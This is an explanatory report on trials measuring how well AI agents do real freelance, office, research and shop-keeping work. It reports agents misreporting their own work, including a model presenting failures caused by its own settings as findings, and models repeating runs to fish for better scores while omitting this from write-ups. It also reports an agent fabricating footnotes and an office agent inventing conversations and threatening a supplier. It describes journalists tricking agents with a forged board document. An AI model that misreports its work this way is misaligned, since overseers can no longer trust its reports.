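| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Successes out of 240 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
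| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | 2–7% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 4–10% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5–13% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 16–26% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 17–27% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35–48% |

Neighbouring scores are often close. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by a single project, which is no reason to prefer it, and the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be luck too. But luck can't explain the rise from 6 successes to 99, or Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects over Opus 5.5. The intervals don't account for judges' mistakes or for whether these projects resemble the rest of the market.

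The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, while the Center for AI Safety's results page gives 15.8%. The higher figure comes from an incomplete run. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. The other 22 were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, and if Fable 5 had failed them all, it would have scored 14.6%.

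A score of 16.1% on 218 projects is 35 successes, which is 14.6% of all 240 projects. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators most likely ran the 22 missing projects and Fable 5 succeeded on three of them.

*The Looming Labor Cliff*, by the technology analyst Hinchcliffe (2026), attributes the November figures to comparisons that Anthropic published when it launched Fable 5.2. It is unclear whether Anthropic or Scale ran the agents. Scale probably judged the results, since its research group, Scale Labs, runs the index's human evaluations and 230 of the 240 projects are private. Fable 5.2's 41.3% is the highest score so far.

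### Better models and better conditions

Agents in 2026 also had far more help than those in 2025. The table compares conditions in the original trial and in July 2026.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | One hour by default for agents in Scale's computer-use scaffold | 24 hours |
| Cost of AI per project | $2.34 on average, always under $30 | Up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
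| Software | A command line or a basic Linux desktop | A Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a graphics processor where needed |
| Review before delivery | None by a separate agent | A critic agent reviews the work and the worker revises it |

One hour is very little for a project that took a professional two days, particularly if rendering a video takes much of that hour. The early scores therefore partly measured what agents could do in so little time.

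The last row of the table may matter most. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work, so it added a second agent to act as a demanding client. This critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The first agent then revises until the critic approves the work or the money runs out. This should catch many of the truncated videos and empty files that caused earlier agents to fail.

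Running Opus 4.6 again under the July conditions would help show how much of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% came from better models. For now, the best evidence comes from models tested in the same round. In July, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both worked in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, with the same software, time limit and critic loop, and Fable 5 had nearly twice as many successes. Most of that gap is probably due to the model. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but it also cost more per token (a piece of a word, the unit developers charge by) and needed a larger budget just to finish.

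The conditions could have changed again by November. If Anthropic used its own scaffold and budget, Fable 5.2's score isn't strictly comparable with the July results. Even the same dollar budget would have bought more work, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than the previous version's. But if Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 ran in the same setup, changed conditions alone can hardly explain Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5.

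Clients have little reason to care whether an improvement comes from the model or the scaffold, but anyone forecasting future scores should care a lot, because developers can gain only once from raising the time limit from one hour to 24.

The larger budgets also affect whether the agent saves money. The average project cost $633, so an attempt with a 15.8% chance of success saves $100 on average before subtracting the agent's cost, if successes are spread evenly across cheap and expensive projects. An attempt that used Fable 5's whole $150 budget would therefore lose money even before anyone checked the result. The typical attempt cost less, because the Center for AI Safety set the cap high enough that most attempts would finish below it. At a 41.3% success rate, the average saving rises to $261, which leaves much more to cover the cost of the agent and the checking.

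### An AI judge that passed too much

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge. The judge opened both sets of files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center calibrated it on four older agents, adjusting a single threshold until the judge passed about 3% of their work, as human evaluators had done. The center then used the same judge on two newer models.

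| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older agents, used for calibration | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Opus 4.8's more than twofold, but it ranked the models in nearly the right order. A developer could use such a judge to tell which of two versions is better, but a headline score from it would be badly inflated.

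One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how poor work can mislead a judge. The brief asked for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the bathroom was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the model in the right program and look around to notice this. AI agents are still weak at operating such programs, which is also why they fail many of the projects.

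The critic loop may have made the problem worse. If an agent keeps revising until an AI critic approves the work, some of the revisions may only make it look better to an AI reviewer. That would help explain why the judge was accurate on older agents but not on the two newer ones. The Center for AI Safety didn't test this explanation, and the judge may instead tend to miss less obvious flaws.

### Longer projects were not harder

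On GDPval, models did worse as tasks got longer. The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in the index by grouping projects by how long the professional had taken. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. The center concluded that a time horizon poorly summarizes how agents perform on these projects, and it still reports the automation rate instead.

Whether agents succeed seems to depend more on the kind of work than on how long it takes a person. A professional can transcribe a piece of music or playtest a game fairly quickly, but current agents can't do either reliably. Yet agents can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The six projects that Manus completed in 2025 were worth $1,720 in total, an average of about $287. This is below the average of $633 for all projects in the index but above the median of $200, so the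 first successes weren't confined to the smallest jobs.

Length may still matter within one kind of work. A ten-minute animation is presumably harder for an agent than a ten-second one, but that difference could disappear when researchers pool animation with data entry and music. The times are also rough, because freelancers reported them from memory or their own records, often in round numbers, and 16% of projects have none. Such errors make any real relationship look weaker. Even so, a client can't assume from a model's time horizon on coding tasks that it will manage a logo or a floor plan of the same length.

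### How well the index represents freelance work

Epoch AI has criticised the index for leaning heavily toward visual work. Its largest categories do include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development and architecture. An agent that can't judge how things look will fail much of the index, even if it does non-visual work such as bookkeeping very well.

Mazeika and colleagues chose this mix partly to correct earlier benchmarks, which concentrated on software and writing, where AI was already strong. They argue that real freelance work is far more varied, but their evidence is weaker than it looks because they classified the names of Upwork's categories and counted each category once, however many jobs it contained. They acknowledge that the jobs themselves are more skewed toward software. The index therefore reflects the kinds of work freelancers do better than it reflects how much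 of each kind they do. Their evidence on project length is stronger. They checked 275 jobs completed by a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers and found that the average time was about the same as in the index.

The index's tilt toward visual work may also help explain the latest jump. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, an analysis of the launch, that Fable 5.2 scores almost twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index but still trails it on AA-Briefcase and on a variant of GDPval. Anthropic lists vision among the new model's improvements. A model that sees better can check its own drawings and 3D models, which would help it more with architecture than with spreadsheets, so the 41.3% should carry more weight for architects than for accountants.

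Epoch also criticizes the index, as it does GDPval and APEX-Agents, for its self-contained briefs and lack of dialogue. The researchers got the briefs from the freelancers after the work was done and asked them to supply anything missing. By then the freelancers knew what their clients had wanted, so in this respect the index is easier than freelancing.

The lack of dialogue can also make the test harder. A client might well have told Fable 5 that the prongs on its engagement ring looked wrong, and the agent might have fixed them in a few minutes. Under the index's rules, the ring counts as a complete failure. A human freelancer who got only one attempt and couldn't ask questions would lose some clients too.

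The designers argue that a fixed brief and a single delivery make the test repeatable. If each agent talked to a different client, part of the difference in scores would come from the clients. This is a good reason for the design, but a high score is better evidence about well-defined projects than about freelancers who spend half their week working out what people want, for whom it is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues caution that an agent scoring 100% might still do worse than people at the work the index leaves out.

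### Related trials

Other trials have used freelance jobs in narrower ways. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) used freelance software engineering jobs worth $1 million in total. Software jobs are convenient because a program can often test whether the code works, but the results cover only one trade. Like the index, Upwork's own trial of 322 completed jobs is limited because it included no jobs that ended in a dispute.

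*Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI and Upwork published in November 2026, reports that freelancers' clients are combining skills in new ways and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. People completed most of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects in the five years before its release. If clients give simpler jobs to AI and hire freelancers for larger ones, agents could keep improving on the index while its projects become steadily less like the work freelancers get.

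## Organisations that test AI on their own staff's work

When an organisation tests AI on its own work, the judges are the people who would have to use the result, whereas judges on the Remote Labor Index have to work out what somebody else's client would have accepted. Staff can also give the agent the same documents and examples they work from. Such trials are realistic, but small and hard for outsiders to repeat.

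Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, runs an informal trial of this kind with each new model. According to *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's customer story about Claude Fable 5, the Cognition developers with the best taste use the model for a real day of work and ask whether they would keep the code. Cognition trusts this more than any benchmark because it has seen models with excellent scores fail as soon as its engineers tried to use them. Anthropic published the story to promote its own product, so the praise for Fable 5 is weak evidence, though the test itself is sensible. Epoch AI has published much more detail about its trials.

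### Three tasks from one researcher's job

In February 2026, Ho tried to automate his own job. He wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that automatic scoring mostly limits benchmarks to tasks with clean answers. He proposed giving up some rigour to test agents on tasks that people at Epoch had done, checking whether the results were good enough to use and repeating the tests as models improved. He chose three tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each.

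The first task was to rebuild the interactive web page for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation. GATE has more than forty parameters, and the calculation that solves it easily becomes unstable. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the academic paper, the original page and descriptions of the graphs. It produced a working website, but many of the site's predictions were far from the real model's, and it lacked a feature for comparing different settings. A visitor who didn't know GATE would probably not have noticed that the graphs were wrong.

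For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write one of Ho's earlier articles, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. It had the survey questions, the results and Epoch's previous posts as a guide to style. The first draft had no graphs or links to sources and left out some of the survey questions. It also gave no evidence for its explanation of why forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark.

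After two rounds of comments from Ho, Claude added the graphs and links, but some of the text in the graphs was in the wrong place, and there were still inaccuracies and unexplained terms throughout. Ho found Claude's writing stilted, but thought its weak data analysis and limited knowledge of his preferences were bigger problems. An employer could help with the last problem by writing the preferences down, but would first have to work out what they are.

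The third task was to publish a finished article by moving it from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. This takes Ho about two hours, most of it tedious. Claude's browser extension opened a menu but reported that nothing had opened. It then copied the text block by block, and after a restart it began reading the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the made-up footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers.

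Ho could throw away a bad draft and lose only an hour, but nobody can recall an email from ten thousand inboxes. An employer might therefore let an agent write drafts long before letting it send mass emails, even if it were equally reliable at both.

Ho found writing the article much easier than building the simulator, but he expected AI to master the simulator first. Machines are often bad at things people find easy, a pattern AI researchers call Moravec's paradox. Staff therefore can't predict which of their tasks AI will take over first by asking which ones they find easy. Ho also acknowledged that some people get much better results from agents than he does.

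The result for the third task is probably the most out of date, because the agents failed at reading and clicking on a screen, and models have since improved a lot at that. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy card game that the model has to play by clicking. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all. At the hardest difficulty, Astra still won only 17%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. A publishing system is quite different from a card game, but an agent that can play the game for hours can presumably also find a menu in a publishing system.

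### Eleven tasks for six models

Epoch turned Ho's exercise into a series called the Epoch Automation Reports, which had its first large trial in October 2026. The eleven tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. As in Ho's test, the tasks were typical of the work Epoch's staff do regularly, but the rules were stricter. Each model had the background and accounts of a new employee and only one attempt, whereas Ho had restarted agents and given them comments.

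Staff then scored the work with the rubric they would apply to an employee, on which 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%. The best models did well on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, but worse when they had to design an informative experiment, interpret its results or pick up a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks, so an organisation that has to keep its data on its own machines was further from automating this work.

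### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of a job

Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, whether measured by time or by difficulty. One reason is that the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. If a rubric has one item for each, a model that only suggests directions scores 50% despite doing much less than half the work.

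Another reason is that one failed requirement can ruin the work that met the others. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget (the limit on how much text each could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own settings had caused them.

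Suppose a tested model would have answered 70% of the questions correctly with enough room. If the failed runs were spread evenly, its measured score would be 0.78 × 70%, or about 55%. In practice the distortion would probably be worse, because models tend to write more on hard questions and some models write more than others. The experiment could then rank a careful model below a hasty one. Even a clear, well-organised write-up with correct arithmetic would mislead readers who trusted it.

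The graphic design task went wrong in a different way. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, but it put so much into a graph that the graph no longer communicated anything well. An Epoch designer who did the same task made a clean, simple chart. A cluttered graph is hard to fix by correcting errors, since every number in it may be right. Somebody has to decide what the reader needs to see and delete the rest, which was most of the designer's job.

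The person who takes over the unfinished work also doesn't know which parts are wrong. If it meets 13 of 20 requirements, they have to check all 20 to find the seven failures. Hong and colleagues suggest that having to evaluate and fix such work may explain why AI's economic impact has lagged behind its benchmark scores.

The October result may also make the models look further from the standard than they are. Epoch would have "rejected or revised" all of the work, but those outcomes are very different for an employer, who would need the whole task done again after a rejection but might need only twenty minutes of work for a revision. Ho says that he usually gets plenty of comments from colleagues when he writes, so many first drafts by Epoch's own staff would presumably miss the standard if nobody could comment on them. Scoring employees under the models' rules, with one attempt and no help,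 would show how much of the missing 35% is due to AI.

### The task that Epoch removed

Epoch originally included a twelfth task, making a basic chart. It dropped the task because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. This is arguably the trial's strongest evidence of substitution, because the staff changed how they work rather than only giving the chart a high score.

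Removing the chart task also affects how to read the main result, because a trial that drops the tasks AI can do will always find that AI fails at the rest. With the chart left in, the result would have been closer to one success in twelve than none in eleven. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, its scores could stay flat for years while AI becomes able to do half of the original tasks. Counting the removed tasks as successes in later rounds would avoid this.

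Epoch doesn't always wait for a score of 100% before handing over a task. It started using Fable 5.1 for the chart even though the model gets it right only most of the time. Anyone who knows the data can probably see within a minute whether a simple chart is acceptable, so an occasional failure wastes little time. The flawed experiment would have taken much longer to catch.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. Under a single heading such as "graphic design", a list of Epoch's work might have combined basic charts, which AI can make, with published graphics, which it can't. The original O*NET is much coarser. It gives computer and information research scientists 15 tasks, one of which is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", and that could describe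 nearly everything they do. Epoch lists more than sixty tasks for AI research alone and thinks it may have missed some. Eleven tasks from five areas can therefore sample only a small part of what Epoch's employees do.

### Newer models and more favourable verdicts

In the November 2026 update, Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard. Those two models lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in that month's *Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2's score as a record 174, up from Fable 5.1's 166 in October. Fable 5.2 had also nearly doubled Opus 5.5's success rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A model can therefore improve clearly in general ability, and greatly at freelance projects, and still not do Epoch's work to the standard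 Epoch expects of an employee.

A weakness that users described in the first days after GPT-6.2 Astra's release might help explain this. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises their reactions: the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to tell what the user wants. It also seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. A benchmark with a precise brief and an automatic grader would hide both faults, but people judging work they asked for would notice them quickly. Epoch may have found different faults.

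Other people who tried the same models on their own work were much more impressed. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra in September and used more than 20 billion tokens trying it on every practical task its team could think of. It concluded that Astra belonged to a new class of models that are fully capable AI engineers. A month later, Astra met 65% of Epoch's requirements.

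The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Epoch also found the best models strongest at engineering. A team that uses 20 billion tokens can try a task many times and learn how to ask for what it wants, whereas Epoch allowed one attempt. Latent Space's testers also chose their tasks as they went along, so their conclusion doesn't include a success rate. Getting early access from a developer may also make testers more enthusiastic, although nothing suggests that this determined their conclusion.

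Results also depend on how much freedom the brief allows. In November, Mollick (2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*) asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. In a single attempt, the model made a video that he judged to be about as good as a human expert's work. Such an open brief lets the model choose something it does well. Epoch's designer had to communicate a particular set of facts and couldn't switch to a more flattering subject, and most paid work has similar constraints. Mollick called the model "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence), defining AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still found that it fell well behind people in parts of many tasks, and his definition doesn't cover most jobs, which involve more than using a computer.

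### Trials on research work

Research is a hard case for job-substitution trials because nobody can write down the right answer beforehand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Those authors were nearly ideal judges because they had worked on the questions themselves, though researchers may be hard to please when someone else approaches their question differently. Two questions are also a very small sample.

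Epoch's own test, InnovationEval, used a measurement instead of the expert's opinion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for improving an AI model after its initial training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one AI chip for 3,000 hours, to develop ideas, test them and try again.

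Neither came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain over the starting point. But it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared methods after equal running time and counted only the part within the rules, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

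The write-ups made the results look better than that. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs many times, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by chance. If the scores of identical runs vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average even when the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

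An employee who did this would lose marks on a rubric, but their manager would also start rechecking all their work, including the parts that were fine. Owen and Bye had to check every result for the same reason, and they argue that this checking undercuts the value of using AI for research.

By the time Epoch finished the test, the training data of newer models probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention where the idea came from, although it had searched its starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched the original, although both apparently knew about the method, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

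Memorisation is a problem for Epoch's office trials as well, because Epoch publishes most of its work. Ho asked Claude to write an article that he had already written. A future model may have been trained on that article, and could do well on the task without being any better at writing new articles. This risk is smaller for organisations that keep their work private.

InnovationEval also sets a very high human baseline. SDPO worked well enough to publish, and most ideas that researchers try don't. If Epoch gave twenty human researchers 3,000 GPU-hours each, probably few would invent anything as good. The models' failure to match SDPO shows that they weren't yet inventing methods at the level of a successful paper, but it doesn't show how they compare with an ordinary researcher on an ordinary project.

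### Why hiring tests may not work on AI

Employers' existing hiring tests may not show whether an AI can do a job, which is one reason to build new tests for AI. Anthropic asks applicants for performance engineering, the work of making its software run faster, to speed up a program on a simulated chip within a few hours. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), Tristan Hume of Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 beat most applicants under the same time limit and that Claude Opus 4.5 then matched even the best. People with unlimited time could still do better. Anthropic still wanted to hire engineers, so it redesigned the test.

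This kind of test is called a work sample, because the applicant does a small piece of the job. In a job tryout, the applicant does the job itself for a trial period. Psychologists measure how well such tests work by correlating people's results with their later performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review of 85 years of research put the correlation at 0.54 for work samples and 0.44 for tryouts. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues corrected the earlier methods and lowered the figure for work samples to 0.33, which still made them one of the better predictors.

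These correlations describe differences between people, so an ability that all applicants share can't affect them, however much the job depends on it. For example, any engineer who can speed up a program on a simulated chip can also remember what the team agreed a few days earlier, so nobody tests for that.

Suppose that performance in a job is *t* × *u*, where *t* is the skill that the test measures and *u* is the ordinary abilities that it doesn't measure because applicants are assumed to have them. If applicants' values of *t* range from 0.4 to 0.9 and *u* is 0.95 for all of them, whoever does best on the test will also do best in the job. Now suppose an agent with a *t* of 0.95 and a *u* of 0.5 takes the test. It gets the highest score, but its job performance is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, the same as that of an applicant who scored only 0.5.

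The test still works for choosing among people, but it fails for the agent because the agent's abilities don't come in the usual human combination. GPT-6 Astra's flawed experiment looks like an example, since a person who could build the whole experiment would very likely have wondered why a fifth of the runs came back empty.

A tryout should reveal more than a work sample, because over several weeks an agent would have to use the abilities that employers normally take for granted. It would also be easier to arrange than a tryout for a person. Unlike with a person, an employer can give the same model the same week's work fifty times to see how often it goes wrong. But the result may not stay valid for long. An employer who hires someone after a tryout gets the person they tested, while a developer may replace a model within a couple of months, and the new version could have different weaknesses.

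### Few tasks, and judges who choose them

Epoch's trial is much closer to a tryout than to a benchmark, and its judges know what the work is for. Its main weakness is that it has only eleven tasks. The table shows the chance that a model would fail all eleven, given the share of such tasks it can do to Epoch's standard. The chances are calculated as if the tasks were a random sample and success on one were independent of success on another.

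| Share of tasks the model can do acceptably | Chance that it fails all eleven |
|---|---|
| 5% | 57% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 30% | 2% |

The trial is therefore good evidence that the models could do less than a third of this kind of work unaided. It can't distinguish a model that could do none of the work from one that could do a tenth, a difference that would matter to an organisation with hundreds of such tasks a year.

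The tasks weren't a random sample either, because staff chose them. Ho looked for tasks that would be difficult for AI but important in his job. Such tasks help show what is holding AI back, but a random week of his work would have contained more email. Picking tasks at random from a record of what employees did last month would give a better estimate of how much of their time AI could take over.

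Staff also decide what counts as good enough, and they generally know when the work is an AI's, which could bias them in either direction. People who enjoy a task may be quick to find flaws in an AI's attempt at it, while people who want to be rid of a tedious task may be forgiving. Mixing in employees' work and hiding who made each piece would help, but in a small organisation the judges would often recognise a colleague's style or remember seeing the work before.

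Part of the standard is also specific to Epoch. An experienced newspaper designer might make an excellent graph and have it sent back because it doesn't match Epoch's style. The designer would learn that style after a few corrections, but a model with one attempt can't, so its failure could reflect either a lack of skill or unfamiliarity with the house style. Giving the tasks to people in their first week at Epoch would help to separate the two, and would be a fairer comparison for an agent given the same background information as a new employee.

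To address the small scale, Ho suggested that people in many other exposed occupations try the same thing on their own work. Their scores would be hard to compare, since a law firm's 65% and a design studio's 65% would come from different rubrics and judges with different standards. Each organisation could still learn a good deal by giving the same private tasks to every new model and keeping the same judges.

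## Agents given a real post or a business to run

Epoch's staff did not have to keep working with a model after it handed in a task, but trials in which an agent runs a business last for weeks or months. That gives customers time to learn how to get the agent to give them things, and staff time to learn which of its instructions to ignore. Most of the published trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that gives AI agents real money and premises and reports what goes wrong.

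### A shop in Anthropic's office

For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the company's chat system. It could also search the web and keep notes. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

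Andon Labs' staff did the physical work, restocking the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment. The dealings with suppliers were therefore partly staged, though the customers and goods were real.

The shop lost money. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and the agent sold many at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Another customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, but the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire the agent, though it thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

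On 31 March the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after noticing that it was 1 April and inventing a meeting at which somebody had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

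### What the simulation left out

Andon Labs had already tested models as vending machine operators in a simulation. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the company's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, gave each model $500 and a simulated machine that cost $2 a day to run. Other AI models played the suppliers, and a formula determined how much customers bought at each price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the same task. In later runs, Sonnet 3.7 averaged about $1,570, roughly triple its starting money, although it lost money running Anthropic's office shop.

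The customers probably explain much of the difference. In the simulation they only chose whether to buy, while in the office they could also ask for a discount and tell their colleagues if they got one. A model can work out a sensible price and still abandon it as soon as somebody complains. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to such requests.

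Some of the strangest behaviour had already appeared in the simulation. In one run, a model wrongly decided that its business had failed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Claudius's messages to the security team look like a similar failure. The simulation could also be run five times, which showed how much luck affects the results, whereas Anthropic couldn't repeat the same month in its office. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average in the original test, but its worst run ended below the $500 it started with.

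### Profits in the office and losses in a newsroom

For the second phase, Anthropic moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes new tools for tracking customers, browsing suppliers' websites and collecting payment before ordering. The agent could also now see what it had paid for each item. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

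Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to make it more disciplined. The boss turned down more than a hundred requests to go easy on customers, but it approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they had many of the same blind spots. An AI supervisor will probably be of little help if it runs on the same model as the agent it supervises.

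It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models. Anthropic kept changing the tools and instructions, and it acknowledges that its employees had grown tired of pressing the agent for discounts. Fewer requests for discounts would raise the agent's earnings even if it were no better at refusing them.

People also continued to prevent expensive mistakes. The agent couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve each purchase. In one case an engineer proposed fixing a price for onions to be bought in January, and both agents were ready to agree to a contract for 400 pounds. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

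Andon Labs had placed similar machines in other AI and technology companies. By August 2025 it had seven machines, with total sales of more than $14,000. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*, the company had tried six models and none had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff intervened regularly. The profits in Anthropic's later report are therefore a real change, but they came after people had spent months adjusting the business.

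Anthropic then tested the agent on customers outside the company by lending a machine to *The Wall Street Journal*. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) reports that the columnist Joanna Stern and her colleagues tried it out. Within days the agent had given away nearly all its stock, according to the Journal article quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*. The staff had talked it into buying a PlayStation 5 "for marketing purposes", which it also gave away. It ordered a live fish too, and the machine lost hundreds of dollars.

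The journalists also tried the set-up with the AI boss. They showed the agents a forged document saying that the company's board had suspended the boss's authority and all profit-making. The boss eventually accepted this, and everything became free again.

The Journal's losses are a poor forecast of what the same agent would lose in an ordinary office, because the newsroom was trying to bankrupt the vending machine. But they do show that the profits depended little on the agent's ability to resist manipulation, since anyone who wanted free snacks and had a few hours could have done what the newsroom did.

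### A café and a shop with human staff

By spring 2026 Andon Labs considered running vending machines too easy for the best models, according to its post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It rented premises for two larger businesses, where the agents also had to hire and manage people.

| | Café in Stockholm | Shop in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | Mid-April 2026 | April 2026 |
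| Agent and model | Mona: Gemini 3.1 Pro, then GPT-5.5 | Luna: Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Starting money | Just over $21,000 | $100,000 |
| What the agent does | Hires staff, orders supplies, arranges permits and supplier accounts | Chooses the stock and brand, sets prices and hours, hires and schedules staff |
| What people do | Make and serve the food and drink | Handle goods and customers, and review serious decisions about staff |
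| Latest result | No profit, and fewer than ten purchases on most days (November) | No profit, and about $60,000 left (September) |

Mona was good at setting up the café. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn and got a permit for outdoor seating. In mid-May, PYMNTS called the café a success in the headline of *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

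The café's finances were less encouraging. By then it had made just over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. AJC's *The barista is human* (2026) notes that much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs. Over two months under Gemini, however, the café spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took in only $9,000. If both sales figures count from the opening, sales were about $5,700 in the first four weeks and only $3,300 in the following month. Presumably, many early customers came out of curiosity about a café run by an AI and didn't return.

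Andon Labs then switched Mona to GPT-5.5. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still unprofitable in November, and that on many days the agent cost at least as much to run as the café took in. That cost could still be low, because the café had so few customers. Ten purchases at $7 each would bring in only $70, far less than a human manager would cost for a day's work. The café could hardly have paid for either.

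The shop in San Francisco sells books, candles, games and prints. Luna hadn't scheduled any staff for opening day, so nobody was there to work, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna had instructions to make a profit, though the founders didn't expect it to.

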